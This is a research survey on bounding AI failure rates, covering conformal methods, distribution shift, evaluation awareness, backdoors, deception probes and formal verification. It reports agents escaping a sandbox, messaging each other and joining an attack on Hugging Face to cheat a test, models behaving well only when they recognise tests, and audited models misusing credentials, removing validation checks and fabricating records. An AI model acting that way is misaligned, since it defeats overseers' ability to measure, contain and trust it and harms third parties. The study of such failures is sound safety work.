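*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which concerns reasoning models that can decline to answer, tightens the inequality by replacing d with the largest rise in the error rate at any fixed setting of the system. Measuring that rise requires graded responses from the new context, which a developer could use to estimate the new error rate directly.

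### Assumptions that link old contexts to new ones

Two assistants could behave identically in every tested context, yet in unfamiliar contexts one could behave well and the other always fail. Any method that uses only test results must give both the same upper bound on the failure rate, and that bound must be high enough to hold for the worse assistant. A developer can justify a lower bound only by assuming something about how behaviour in tested contexts relates to behaviour in new ones. Inspecting the weights might distinguish the two assistants, but only with a theory of what the weights imply for untested contexts.

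| Assumption | What it allows | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Test and use draw contexts from the same source | The tested bound applies unchanged | Under any shift |
| Only the mix of contexts changes | Testers can reweight their results | The test lacks some contexts, or behaviour within a context changes |
| No context is more than c times as common in use as in the test | The rate in use is at most c times the tested rate | New kinds of input appear, or many users copy one prompt |
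| Similar contexts produce similar behaviour | Testers can extrapolate to nearby contexts | A small change in wording changes the response |
| Contexts change slowly and someone reports failures | Developers can adjust a safeguard during use | Contexts change suddenly, or failures go unnoticed |

The assumption about c is especially useful for rare failures. If c is 10, a bound of 1 in 100,000 becomes 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100. Wu and Hilton's idea of a test distribution wide enough to include every possible real input would guarantee that c is finite, but c might still be enormous.

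People commonly assume that a system will behave similarly in similar contexts, but this is often wrong. Littlewood and Strigini rejected the assumption for software in general. When Angell and colleagues had harmful requests reworded, their estimates for the same request changed by several orders of magnitude.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches an error rate to a series of predictions, whatever the quality of the predictor. It works in four steps:

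1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the predictor gives it.
2. Calculate the score of the correct answer for each of n calibration cases, where the correct answer is known.
3. Sort these scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 - α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the permitted error.
4. For a new case, output every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold.

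With 999 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If the new case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore ranks among the first 900 at least 90% of the time, and whenever it does, the output includes the correct answer. A poor predictor meets the same target by listing more answers.

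The argument requires the calibration cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are cards from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes the odds for the next. Last month's conversations and one from today are not exchangeable if users' habits have changed since.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 cases, the true figure for any one set will usually lie between 88% and 92%. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* notes that a measured error rate above the target doesn't contradict the theorem. The 90% is also an average over contexts. If one question in ten is about law, a system could reach 90% overall by being right on 95% of the other questions and 45% of the legal ones.

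Bounding the rate of rare failures still takes a lot of data. The position in step 3 cannot exceed n, so the error rate α cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1). An error rate of 1 in 100,000 would take at least 99,999 calibration cases.

### Predicting behaviour from the model's internal state

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) tried to predict what a model would do before it wrote anything. They recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the 18th of its 32 layers as it processed the last token of each prompt. They trained a probe, here a linear classifier, to predict the model's behaviour from those activations. The behaviours included which option the model would choose after reasoning, whether it would refuse, and whether it would break a required format. The system used the probe's prediction if its confidence was above a threshold. Otherwise, the model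 responded as usual.

The target was 90% accuracy on the probe's confident predictions. On a mixture of jailbreak attempts and harmless prompts, the probe was confident in 83% of cases and met the target. It also met the target on two sets of questions, some of them unanswerable, but was confident in only 44% of cases on one and just over 15% on the other. When the model had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, accuracy fell as low as 84%, and on one of three datasets the probe was never confident enough to predict.

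The 84% doesn't contradict the theorem, because Ashok and May set the threshold differently from the steps above. They took the lowest confidence at which at least 90% of the predictions on held-out data were right, without allowing for luck. If 20 held-out cases passed the threshold and 18 were right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Even a properly conformal threshold would give 90% only over all cases, and the figure for the confident ones could be lower. The results are useful measurements, not guarantees.

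Ashok and May also tested the probe under shift, by training and calibrating it on several datasets and applying it to one they had left out. Using its predictions in place of full responses reduced computation by 81% on average and lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. In the tests without shift, the reduction was 65% and accuracy rose slightly. The averages cover different tasks, but the larger reduction suggests that the probe was confident more often on unfamiliar data, even though using its predictions there lowered accuracy. An early warning system should be confident less often on unfamiliar data.

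The probe also did worse on longer responses, and could not predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. It would also have trouble predicting false claims about tool use, because it makes its prediction once the assistant has read the prompt, before a search times out.

### From prediction sets to failure rates

Conformal risk control applies the same reasoning to the rate of a harmful outcome. It needs a system with an adjustable safeguard, such as a filter that withholds doubtful replies, and a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the filter becomes stricter. In the tool example, the loss is 1 if a false claim reaches the user and 0 otherwise. The developer tries each setting of the filter on n calibration replies and chooses the least strict one for which

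(total loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the worst possible result on the next reply. With 999 calibration replies and a target of 1%, the filter may let through at most nine false claims. If the next reply is exchangeable with those 999, the chance that it still contains a false claim after filtering is at most 1%.

A filter can meet this target by withholding nearly everything. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies a stricter version that limits the error among the replies users actually receive. If the model's error rate without a filter is μ, and μ is above the target α, then the filter must withhold at least

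(μ - α) / (1 - α)

of all replies. This follows from the best case, in which every withheld reply would have been wrong. One model with 72 billion weights had an average error of 24% when it extracted names from text, so a 10% target would require withholding at least 15.6% of its output. On a set of open questions where the average error was 80%, the minimum was 78%. No improvement in the statistics can lower these figures, so a developer should measure the unfiltered error rate first.

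Certificates were rare even without any shift. Kotte compared three statistical bounds on 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, and the most successful bound certified 80 of them at strict targets.

### What reweighting can repair

When only the mix of contexts changes, testers can correct their results by giving each test case a weight of Q(x)/P(x). In the example of the unreliable search service, each timed-out turn gets a weight of 5, because such turns are five times as common in use as in testing. Weighting gives the correct rate of 50 in 100,000. Conformal methods can use the same weights by choosing the threshold according to the total weight of the cases below it instead of their number.

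The correction makes the estimate less precise because it relies on the failure rate after a timeout, which can be measured only on turns that timed out. If the test had 100,000 turns, only 1,000 of them timed out, and ten of those contained a false claim. The 95% interval for the failure rate after a timeout is 0.48% to 1.83%, so these failures could contribute between 24 and 92 in 100,000 to the rate in use.

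Reweighting can't provide evidence about contexts that the test left out. It also needs the correct weights, which developers usually have to estimate from samples of old and new traffic, and it works only if the system responds to each context as it did in the test.

That last assumption can fail even when what users send stays the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the models and questions the same and varied two settings that operators often change. These were quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, and temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely answer.

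They tested eight small models on tasks with fixed lists of answers, using 12 combinations of settings and aiming for the output to include the correct answer 90% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, they examined one combination with heavy quantisation and low temperature. The output included the correct answer 90.2% of the time when they calibrated with the same settings, but only 63.9% on average, and 50.8% in the worst case, when they calibrated with one of the other 11 combinations.

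Temperature probably accounts for much of this. At a low temperature, a model that prefers a wrong answer gives the correct one almost no probability, so the correct answer's score exceeds a threshold calibrated at a higher temperature. The effect varied across models and datasets, and some mismatches raised the figure above 90%. Calibrating for every combination and using the highest threshold restores the guarantee, but the model then lists more answers, and the operator must know all possible settings in advance.

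### Larger shifts and adjustment during use

Kotte also calibrated filters on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's error rate exceeded the target. After filtering, the error rate still exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. A monitor that received feedback on every outcome certified none of the 16, which is the right result when a target cannot be met.

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts its threshold after each observed outcome to try to cope with shift. Kotte reports that it reduced violations from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually, but failed on the same 14 sudden changes. However, the printed update rule lowers the threshold after errors, which lets more answers through. If the experiments used the rule as printed, neither result is good evidence about adaptive methods in general.

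Even a correct adaptive method usually limits only the long-run average. A 1% average failure rate over a year allows no failures for 11 months and a 12% rate in the last. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, raise this objection about a model that an organisation keeps training on its own data. They propose a filter that accumulates evidence separately for each possible threshold, and its error limit is meant to hold at every moment. The filter depends on feedback about which answers were right, but in the tool example users often won't notice that a search never happened.

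### Users who search for failures

An average failure rate is a poor guide to how often a model will fail when someone chooses prompts to make it fail. If a model always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others, a user who tries 10,000 random prompts has a 63% chance of finding a failure, and a script can easily send that many. If the user publishes the prompt and it comes to make up 1% of all traffic, the overall failure rate rises from 0.01% to about 1%. Exchangeability does not hold here, because the attacker chooses each prompt after seeing how the previous ones worked.

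Most attackers will do better than random guessing, because they can keep rewording a request that failed. The probe's good results on jailbreak attempts don't show how well it would work against such attackers, because Ashok and May used a fixed collection of prompts. An attacker who knew about the probe could look for prompts that it misclassifies.

A guarantee against attackers could bound the failure probability of the worst possible prompt, but no sample of prompts can establish such a bound. A weaker guarantee treats a whole attack as one trial. Suppose 300 testers work independently, each gets 1,000 attempts, and none succeeds. By the 3/n rule, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of such attacks succeed. This covers only attackers with similar skill, tools and patience, so the developer has to specify these, just as they would specify the context distribution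 for other guarantees.

A 1% chance of success per attacker may still be too high. If 100 attackers each have an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, and if that attacker shares the method, others can use it too. A developer can reduce the damage by limiting the number of attempts and quickly fixing the flaws that attackers find, and can include these measures in the system that the guarantee describes.

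### Agents that create their own inputs

In a long task, a small chance at each step of reaching a situation unlike anything in the tests adds up. If an agent's chance is 1 in 1,000 per step, it has a 39% chance of reaching such a situation within 500 steps. The total variation distance between tested and actual runs could then be as high as 0.39, which is too large for the inequality to give a useful bound.

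Steps within a run are not exchangeable either, because each depends on the one before. Testers can avoid this problem by counting a whole run as one trial, as Lumos does with conversations, but that gives a rate per task instead of per action.

*CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate phone apps. It aims to keep the share of the agent's executed actions that are harmful within a limit chosen by the user, and it acknowledges that distribution shift and dependence over time make such guarantees harder. The safeguard can itself cause a shift, because blocking an action may lead the agent to screens it never reached during calibration.

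### What had covered the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of several models, with some safeguards off to show what the models could do. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that OpenAI had tested and validated, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They were not supposed to have access to the internet or to each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated anyway, and that about 700 tried to cheat on the test by taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

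Several assumptions about the test were wrong. The sandbox had flaws that nobody knew about, and agents stuck on a task searched for these flaws much as a hostile user would. Many tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

The 1,200 runs also weren't independent, because one agent's message became another's input. OpenAI's technical report describes this situation as outside the typical distribution of the models' training. A tester who had counted each run as a separate trial would have greatly overestimated how much evidence they had.

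None of OpenAI's published forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol applied to this context. They covered ChatGPT conversations and employees' coding work, whereas these were hacking tests without the usual safeguards. METR also attributes about 95% of the agents involved to a different, internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. For the tests, OpenAI relied on the sandbox. "Tested and validated" describes the sandbox and gives no upper bound on how often the agents inside would try to break out, so it was not a behavioural guarantee.

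A guarantee for the company's products would not have carried over to the test setting either. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its level in the test setting. The rate of this behaviour can differ more than a hundredfold between two contexts that one company controls, even when the model weights are the same. The reduction is not itself an upper bound on how often the behaviour occurs in production, since one hundredth of a 50% rate would still be 1 in 200.

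OpenAI has since tried to restrict the contexts its models can reach. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it accepts that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, and that it cannot yet fully rely on their alignment (their tendency to act as intended) to prevent harm. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use that involves tools. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape the sandbox, which tests it against attackers that search for weaknesses instead of a fixed list of attacks. If they fail, OpenAI has evidence that the sandbox can contain attackers of that strength, but it will need new evidence when it trains a stronger model.

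## When the model can tell a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, or its reasoning as if it were. This awareness can cause a distribution shift because it lets the model distinguish tests from real use. Testers usually respond to a shift by adding the missing contexts to the test set, but this shift is harder to fix than most because the model may recognise the added contexts as tests too.

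Researchers use the term for three different things. A model may be able to recognise a test, it may mention the test in its reasoning (verbalised awareness), and it may act differently because of it. Only a change in conduct directly breaks a guarantee. If the assistant from the tool example recognises every test but falsely claims to have searched just as often in tests as in real use, the bound established by testing still holds.

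### How often models recognise tests

Williams and colleagues measured recognition and verbalised awareness in GPT-5.2. To measure recognition, they gave a separate copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether it came from a test or from ordinary use. They used other monitors to check the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how the response will be overseen or graded.

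| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
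| OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real traffic largely involved people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. These figures show what GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked directly, but not whether it considers the question while working on a task.

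A model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it hasn't recognised one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models using a linear probe on their activations. At its best layer, the probe separated test prompts from real conversations in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7. But another model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts. The probe's score for a prompt also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, since the correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value. The test prompts came from benchmarks and the real ones from chat logs, so the probe may partly have picked up differences in style.

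The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, likewise distinguishes unprompted awareness of testing from the ability to recognise a test when asked. The institute found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 brought up testing less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that both could distinguish tests from deployment when prompted. If one model mentions testing less often than another, that doesn't necessarily mean it is less able to recognise a test.

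Verbalised awareness has nevertheless often risen. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI saw it rise from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run in 2025. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that search for files such as grader.py and reason about what the grader will reward. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives rates of verbalised awareness of 10 to 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model verbalised awareness too often for the results to be reliable.

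### The identical-record argument

Awareness leads to a general argument against relying on tests. Applied to the tool example, it runs as follows:

1. The assistant can recognise when someone is testing it.
2. It reports its searches honestly whenever it recognises a test, and sometimes makes false claims otherwise.
3. Its test record is then the same as that of an assistant that never makes false claims.
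4. The record therefore cannot show which assistant the testers have, so it cannot limit the rate of false claims in use.

The argument seems to need perfect recognition, but much less is enough. Let t be the share of tests that the assistant recognises, f the share of real conversations that it mistakes for tests, and q its rate of false claims when it suspects nothing. If it never makes a false claim when it suspects a test, then

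rate in tests = (1 - t) × q, and rate in use = (1 - f) × q

Suppose the assistant recognises tests as well as the detector did on OpenAI-Proof QA, so t is 98.89% and f is 5.38%. If q is 1%, it has a 97% chance of passing 300 tests without a false claim. An assistant with the same 1% rate that could not recognise tests would have only a 5% chance. In real use, the assistant that recognises tests makes 946 false claims per 100,000 turns, which is 85 times its rate in tests. At the recognition rate for scheming tests, its rate in real use would be roughly 9,500 times its rate in tests.

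Imperfect recognition limits how badly the model can behave without being exposed. If q were 100%, 300 tests would have a 96% chance of exposing the assistant, because it would fail to recognise about three of them. Mistaking real conversations for tests constrains it little, because it then behaves well in only another 5% of cases.

The conclusion that tests cannot put an upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour in use holds only if the testers know nothing else about the system. Suppose they start 90% confident that the assistant is safe. They think there is a 9% chance that it misbehaves openly and a 1% chance that it behaves well only in tests. A long run of clean tests rules out open misbehaviour and raises their confidence to 90/91, or 98.9%. More clean tests can't raise it further. The testers could still give a guarantee at 95% confidence, but for 99.9% they would need some other reason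 to think that the assistant is very unlikely to behave well only in tests.

### How likely is good behaviour only in tests?

Training could make a model behave differently in tests and real use without the model planning to. Developers reward models in artificial tasks that resemble tests, so good conduct may become tied to the features of those tasks. Training also rewards a model for working out what the grader wants. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, compared versions of the open model OLMo 3 saved at successive stages of post-training. Verbalised awareness of being evaluated was similar after training on example responses and after training on preferences, but substantially higher after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

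Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 gives reasons to think the opposite, including experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty researchers have had in deliberately producing coherently or subtly misaligned models. It also argues that the model's limited reliability on complex tasks makes it less likely that it could undermine its own alignment assessment. This last reason should weaken as models improve, and it applies mainly to deliberate deception, which takes more skill than a habit tied to the format of a test.

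Some models behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts Anthropic's models to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding benchmark, so it doesn't behave well in every test.

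Telling models that someone may be monitoring them can have a similar effect. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes a study of ten mostly older models by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues. The models faced everyday dilemmas in which a rule conflicted with a value such as sympathy. When told that their answers might be monitored, they followed the rule 5 to 50 percentage points more often, depending on the model. The researchers told the models outright about the monitoring and gave them only two options, so the study provides little evidence about real products.

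### When awareness makes a model look worse

Awareness of a test can make a model look less safe than it is, the opposite of the usual worry. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations during real use of Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5% of real ones.

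The result depended heavily on what the model thought the test was measuring. It succeeded in 61.3% of runs where it correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where it thought it should resist malicious instructions hidden in the text. A model that treats a genuine warning as an attack will ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately.

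*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, a small open-weight model. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of instruction-following than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. Testers therefore can't correct results with a single discount for awareness. An upper bound stays valid if awareness makes the model behave worse in tests, but the developer can rely on that only if they know the direction of the error.

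### Changing awareness inside a model

To find out whether awareness changes a model's conduct, researchers can alter the model's activations, a technique called steering. They find a direction in the activations that distinguishes tests from real use, then add or subtract it while the model runs. Hobbhahn reports that reducing awareness increased covert misbehaviour and increasing awareness reduced it. In Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Hobbhahn also describes, suppressing features for fake or suspicious content reduced verbalised awareness and increased misaligned behaviour.

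Anthropic ran similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.6. In the system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, and limited effects elsewhere. The model may be more likely to help with misuse when it doesn't detect a test. But checking for a test may also be part of how the model detects misuse. In that case it would run the same check in real use, and the steered model would behave worse than the released one.

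Feng and colleagues show why such results are hard to interpret. Working mainly with QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, they compared each neuron's activity in sentences that mentioned a test with its activity in the rest of the same reasoning, and ranked the neurons by the size of the difference. When they held the top 5,000 at their average level from the other sentences, the rate of verbalised awareness, which had ranged from 12.6% to 51.8% depending on the model and benchmark, fell to at most 1.4%.

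QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests. To check whether the missing mentions of a test explained this, the team looked at questions on which the model never mentioned one, with or without the change. Holding 30,000 neurons fixed reduced refusals on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding randomly chosen neurons fixed reduced them only to 54.5%. Something other than the text about tests clearly caused the drop.

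The same neurons also feed directly into the model's internal signal for refusing. When the team preserved that part of their output, about half of the lost refusals returned while verbalised awareness stayed low. The team attributes 48 to 57% of the fall in refusals to this direct effect and 4 to 10% to the missing text. The remaining 39 to 47% is an upper limit on the effect of unspoken awareness, since it also includes any other internal changes.

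Testers who suppress a model's awareness of being tested to see how it normally behaves may therefore accidentally weaken its safety training and overestimate how much it misbehaves in real use. This detailed breakdown covers only one model and one type of conduct, so the proportions could be quite different for false claims about tool use.

Researchers also dispute why the conduct changes. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers steered a small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20b, with features linked to sycophancy, and its awareness of being tested rose about as much as when they used features linked to scheming. A model that tries to meet a researcher's expectations could therefore look much like one that is hiding an aim. The distinction affects what to expect in a new setting, but it does not change a rate that has already been measured.

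### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A theorem from cryptography formalises the identical-record problem. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's output when the input carries a secret signal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can give any model a backdoor that no tester can feasibly detect by running the model, whichever inputs they pick.

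Like most of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. It also assumes that the tester has realistic limits on computing power. It concerns supervised classifiers, which assign labels to inputs, and a trainer who inserts the backdoor on purpose. It doesn't imply that ordinary training produces such backdoors by accident.

A second, much narrower result covers testers who can inspect everything, including the weights and training data. It applies only to particular learning algorithms that use random features, but for those even full access doesn't help, so access to the weights cannot be a universal solution.

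An undetectable backdoor of the kind the theorem describes leaves the average failure rate on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. If those inputs set it off at any noticeable rate, testers could find it by sampling them. But the backdoor defeats a guarantee against attackers, because whoever holds the secret can cause a failure at will. A model that behaves well only in tests poses a different problem, because its trigger, real use, may be common but testers cannot sample it before release.

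### Claims about hidden aims

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) apply the identical-record argument to regulation in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53, and argue that regulators increasingly want evidence about properties that tests cannot verify, such as the absence of hidden objectives. They call a safety claim "fragile", though it may still be true, if independent parties cannot reproduce the check or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim.

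Their table sorts claims by the evidence they need. "Mechanistic" evidence comes from inside the model.

| Claim | Behavioural evidence | Mechanistic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias or lack of robustness | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has an ability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

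The row on abilities is correct, since a single success shows that the model has the ability, but the row on bias and robustness is too generous. If a model treats people more fairly when it recognises a test, the test understates its bias in real use, and measurements of its honesty have the same problem.

Behavioural evidence is insufficient to establish a model's objectives, but a behavioural guarantee only limits what the model does. A developer who has counted false claims about tool use in a million real conversations has evidence about conduct in use, whether or not the model has a hidden objective. This evidence is still inadequate for circumstances that have not yet arisen, because a model that would do serious damage only in rare circumstances would leave the same record in ordinary use as one that never would.

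Seth and Sankarapu consider the objection that aviation and medicine manage with tests and safety cases. They reply that physics and chemistry limit the conditions in which aircraft and medical devices operate, and that nothing comparable yet limits frontier AI. They would revise their position substantially if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

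### More realistic tests

One way to weaken the argument is to make tests harder to recognise. The detector flagged 5.12% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones. By the formula above, the rates in simulation and in use are therefore within 1% of each other if the assistant acts on the same cues as the detector. A model may still be able to tell the two kinds of conversation apart, because it could use a cue that the detector missed.

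Small changes to a test may also make a model less likely to recognise it as one. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depends more on the plausibility of the task than on the realism of the scenario, and that removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated awareness even in capable models. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments for alignment tests.

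OpenAI has warned, according to Infobae, that a setting that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal a test to the model, even when the simulation starts from a real conversation.

### Evidence from activations

Researchers can also use probes to detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which linear probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses in realistic concealment scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only 10 in 100,000 responses were deceptive, false alarms would outnumber correct flags by about 100 to 1. People could then use the probe to choose which responses to check, but not to estimate how often deception happens.

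The 95 to 99% figure also applies only to the kind of deception in the experiment. Researchers need examples with known answers to train or check a probe, and nobody has confirmed examples of a model successfully hiding an aim in real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a partial substitute, a model trained to produce a marker when it recognises a test rather than say so in words. The marker gives interpretability methods something definite to look for, but it was only weakly associated with the original model's verbalised awareness, at 0.26 where 1 is perfect agreement.

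Seth and Sankarapu propose combining a probe with two other checks, so that no single method decides the result. The developer would switch off or replace internal components to see whether they cause the behaviour, and would show that the relevant internal pattern appeared during safety training. An independent verifier would reproduce all of this in a secure computing environment, with minimum scores fixed beforehand. They consider probes and smaller-scale component tests feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion weights. Full component tests on the largest models are not yet feasible in such an environment.

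Outside evaluators would first need access to the model's internals, which they rarely have. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without such access, governments and independent testers may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control.

### Searching for planted aims

Researchers can test an audit by training a hidden aim into a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. Anthropic researchers ran such an exercise in 2025, and three of the four teams succeeded. The team that failed could only query the model. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the teams with interpretability tools did materially better than the team without access to the training data. Because the teams with the tools also had the data, the exercise can't show how much the tools contributed.

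The sample is also small, with three of four teams succeeding. If the teams were independent trials of one method, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for its success rate would run from 19% to 99%. Using a success rate on planted aims to rule out aims that arise by accident in training also assumes that both kinds are equally easy to find.

Automated audits have found real misbehaviour too. According to Infobae, OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures. The agents have found models that used other people's credentials to finish tasks, removed validation checks that were in the way, and fabricated records without telling the user. These discoveries prove that problems exist, but a search that finds nothing can give an upper bound on misbehaviour only if OpenAI knows how often its auditors miss problems of the same kind.

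## Guarantees by mathematical proof

Formal verification proves that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody thought to try. Unlike an audit, it cannot miss a failure within that set, and it does not depend on whether the model can detect tests. Researchers can produce such proofs for networks with a few hundred neurons. For large language models, they have so far proved bounds mainly on short responses to single prompts, and much of the effort has moved to the software around the model.

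### Pushing bounds through a network

A verifier needs a network, a set of inputs and a specification. For an image classifier, the set might contain every image that differs from a given photo by at most 1% in the brightness of each pixel, and the specification might require the same label for all of them. No computer could run the network on every such image, so the verifier calculates with ranges instead of single values.

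The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which works out the lowest and highest value each neuron could take and passes both to the next layer. Take a network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

h1 = max(0, 2x)

h2 = max(0, 2x - 1)

y = h1 - h2

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. It holds, because y ranges from 0 to 1. But interval arithmetic can't prove it. It puts h1 between 0 and 2 and h2 between 0 and 1, so its upper bound on y is 2 - 0 = 2. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 for the first neuron and at most 0.5 for the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on the same x.

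Splitting the input range solves the problem here:

| Range of x | h1 | h2 | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | -1 to 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The last three rows cover every possible x, and y stays at or below 1.5 in each, which completes the proof.

The bounds get looser with depth because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Suppose one layer computes the sum and the difference of two numbers, and the next layer takes half the sum and half the difference of those. The second layer returns the original two numbers, but interval arithmetic gives each a range twice as wide as before. Large added constants can keep every value positive, so that the max(0, ...) step changes nothing. After ten such pairs of layers, the bounds are 1,024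 times too wide.

Better tools keep track of how each neuron depends on the input, which removes the error in this second example. Errors still arise at neurons that are zero for some inputs in the set and positive for others. A verifier can split the problem into cases at each of these neurons, but 300 of them give about 10^90 combinations. Good tools rule out most combinations early, but the worst case remains infeasible to compute.

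The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares verification tools every year. Most of the networks it has used have between a few thousand and a few million weights. One long-standing set of problems uses 45 networks of 300 neurons each that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. A typical property to check in these networks is that one output stays below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. For image classifiers, the usual property is that a small change to the image does not change the label.

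Randomised smoothing can handle larger networks. It adds random noise to the input many times and returns the label that the network gives most often. If that label wins with probability at least p (above one half) under noise with standard deviation σ, then no change to the input smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and R measures straight-line distance between inputs. If p is 0.9, R is about 1.28σ. Testers have to estimate p by sampling, so the certificate carries a confidence level. Even 100,000 samples that all agree certify a distance of less than 4σ at 99.9% confidence. The certificate shows that the answer is stable under small changes, but the answer could still be wrong or harmful.

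### The tree of possible responses

None of these methods fits a language model well. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) points out that existing verifiers assume a network with one fixed output per input, whereas a language model draws each token at random and feeds it back in. The paper's own verifier runs the model normally and tracks the output probabilities, without analysing the network's layers.

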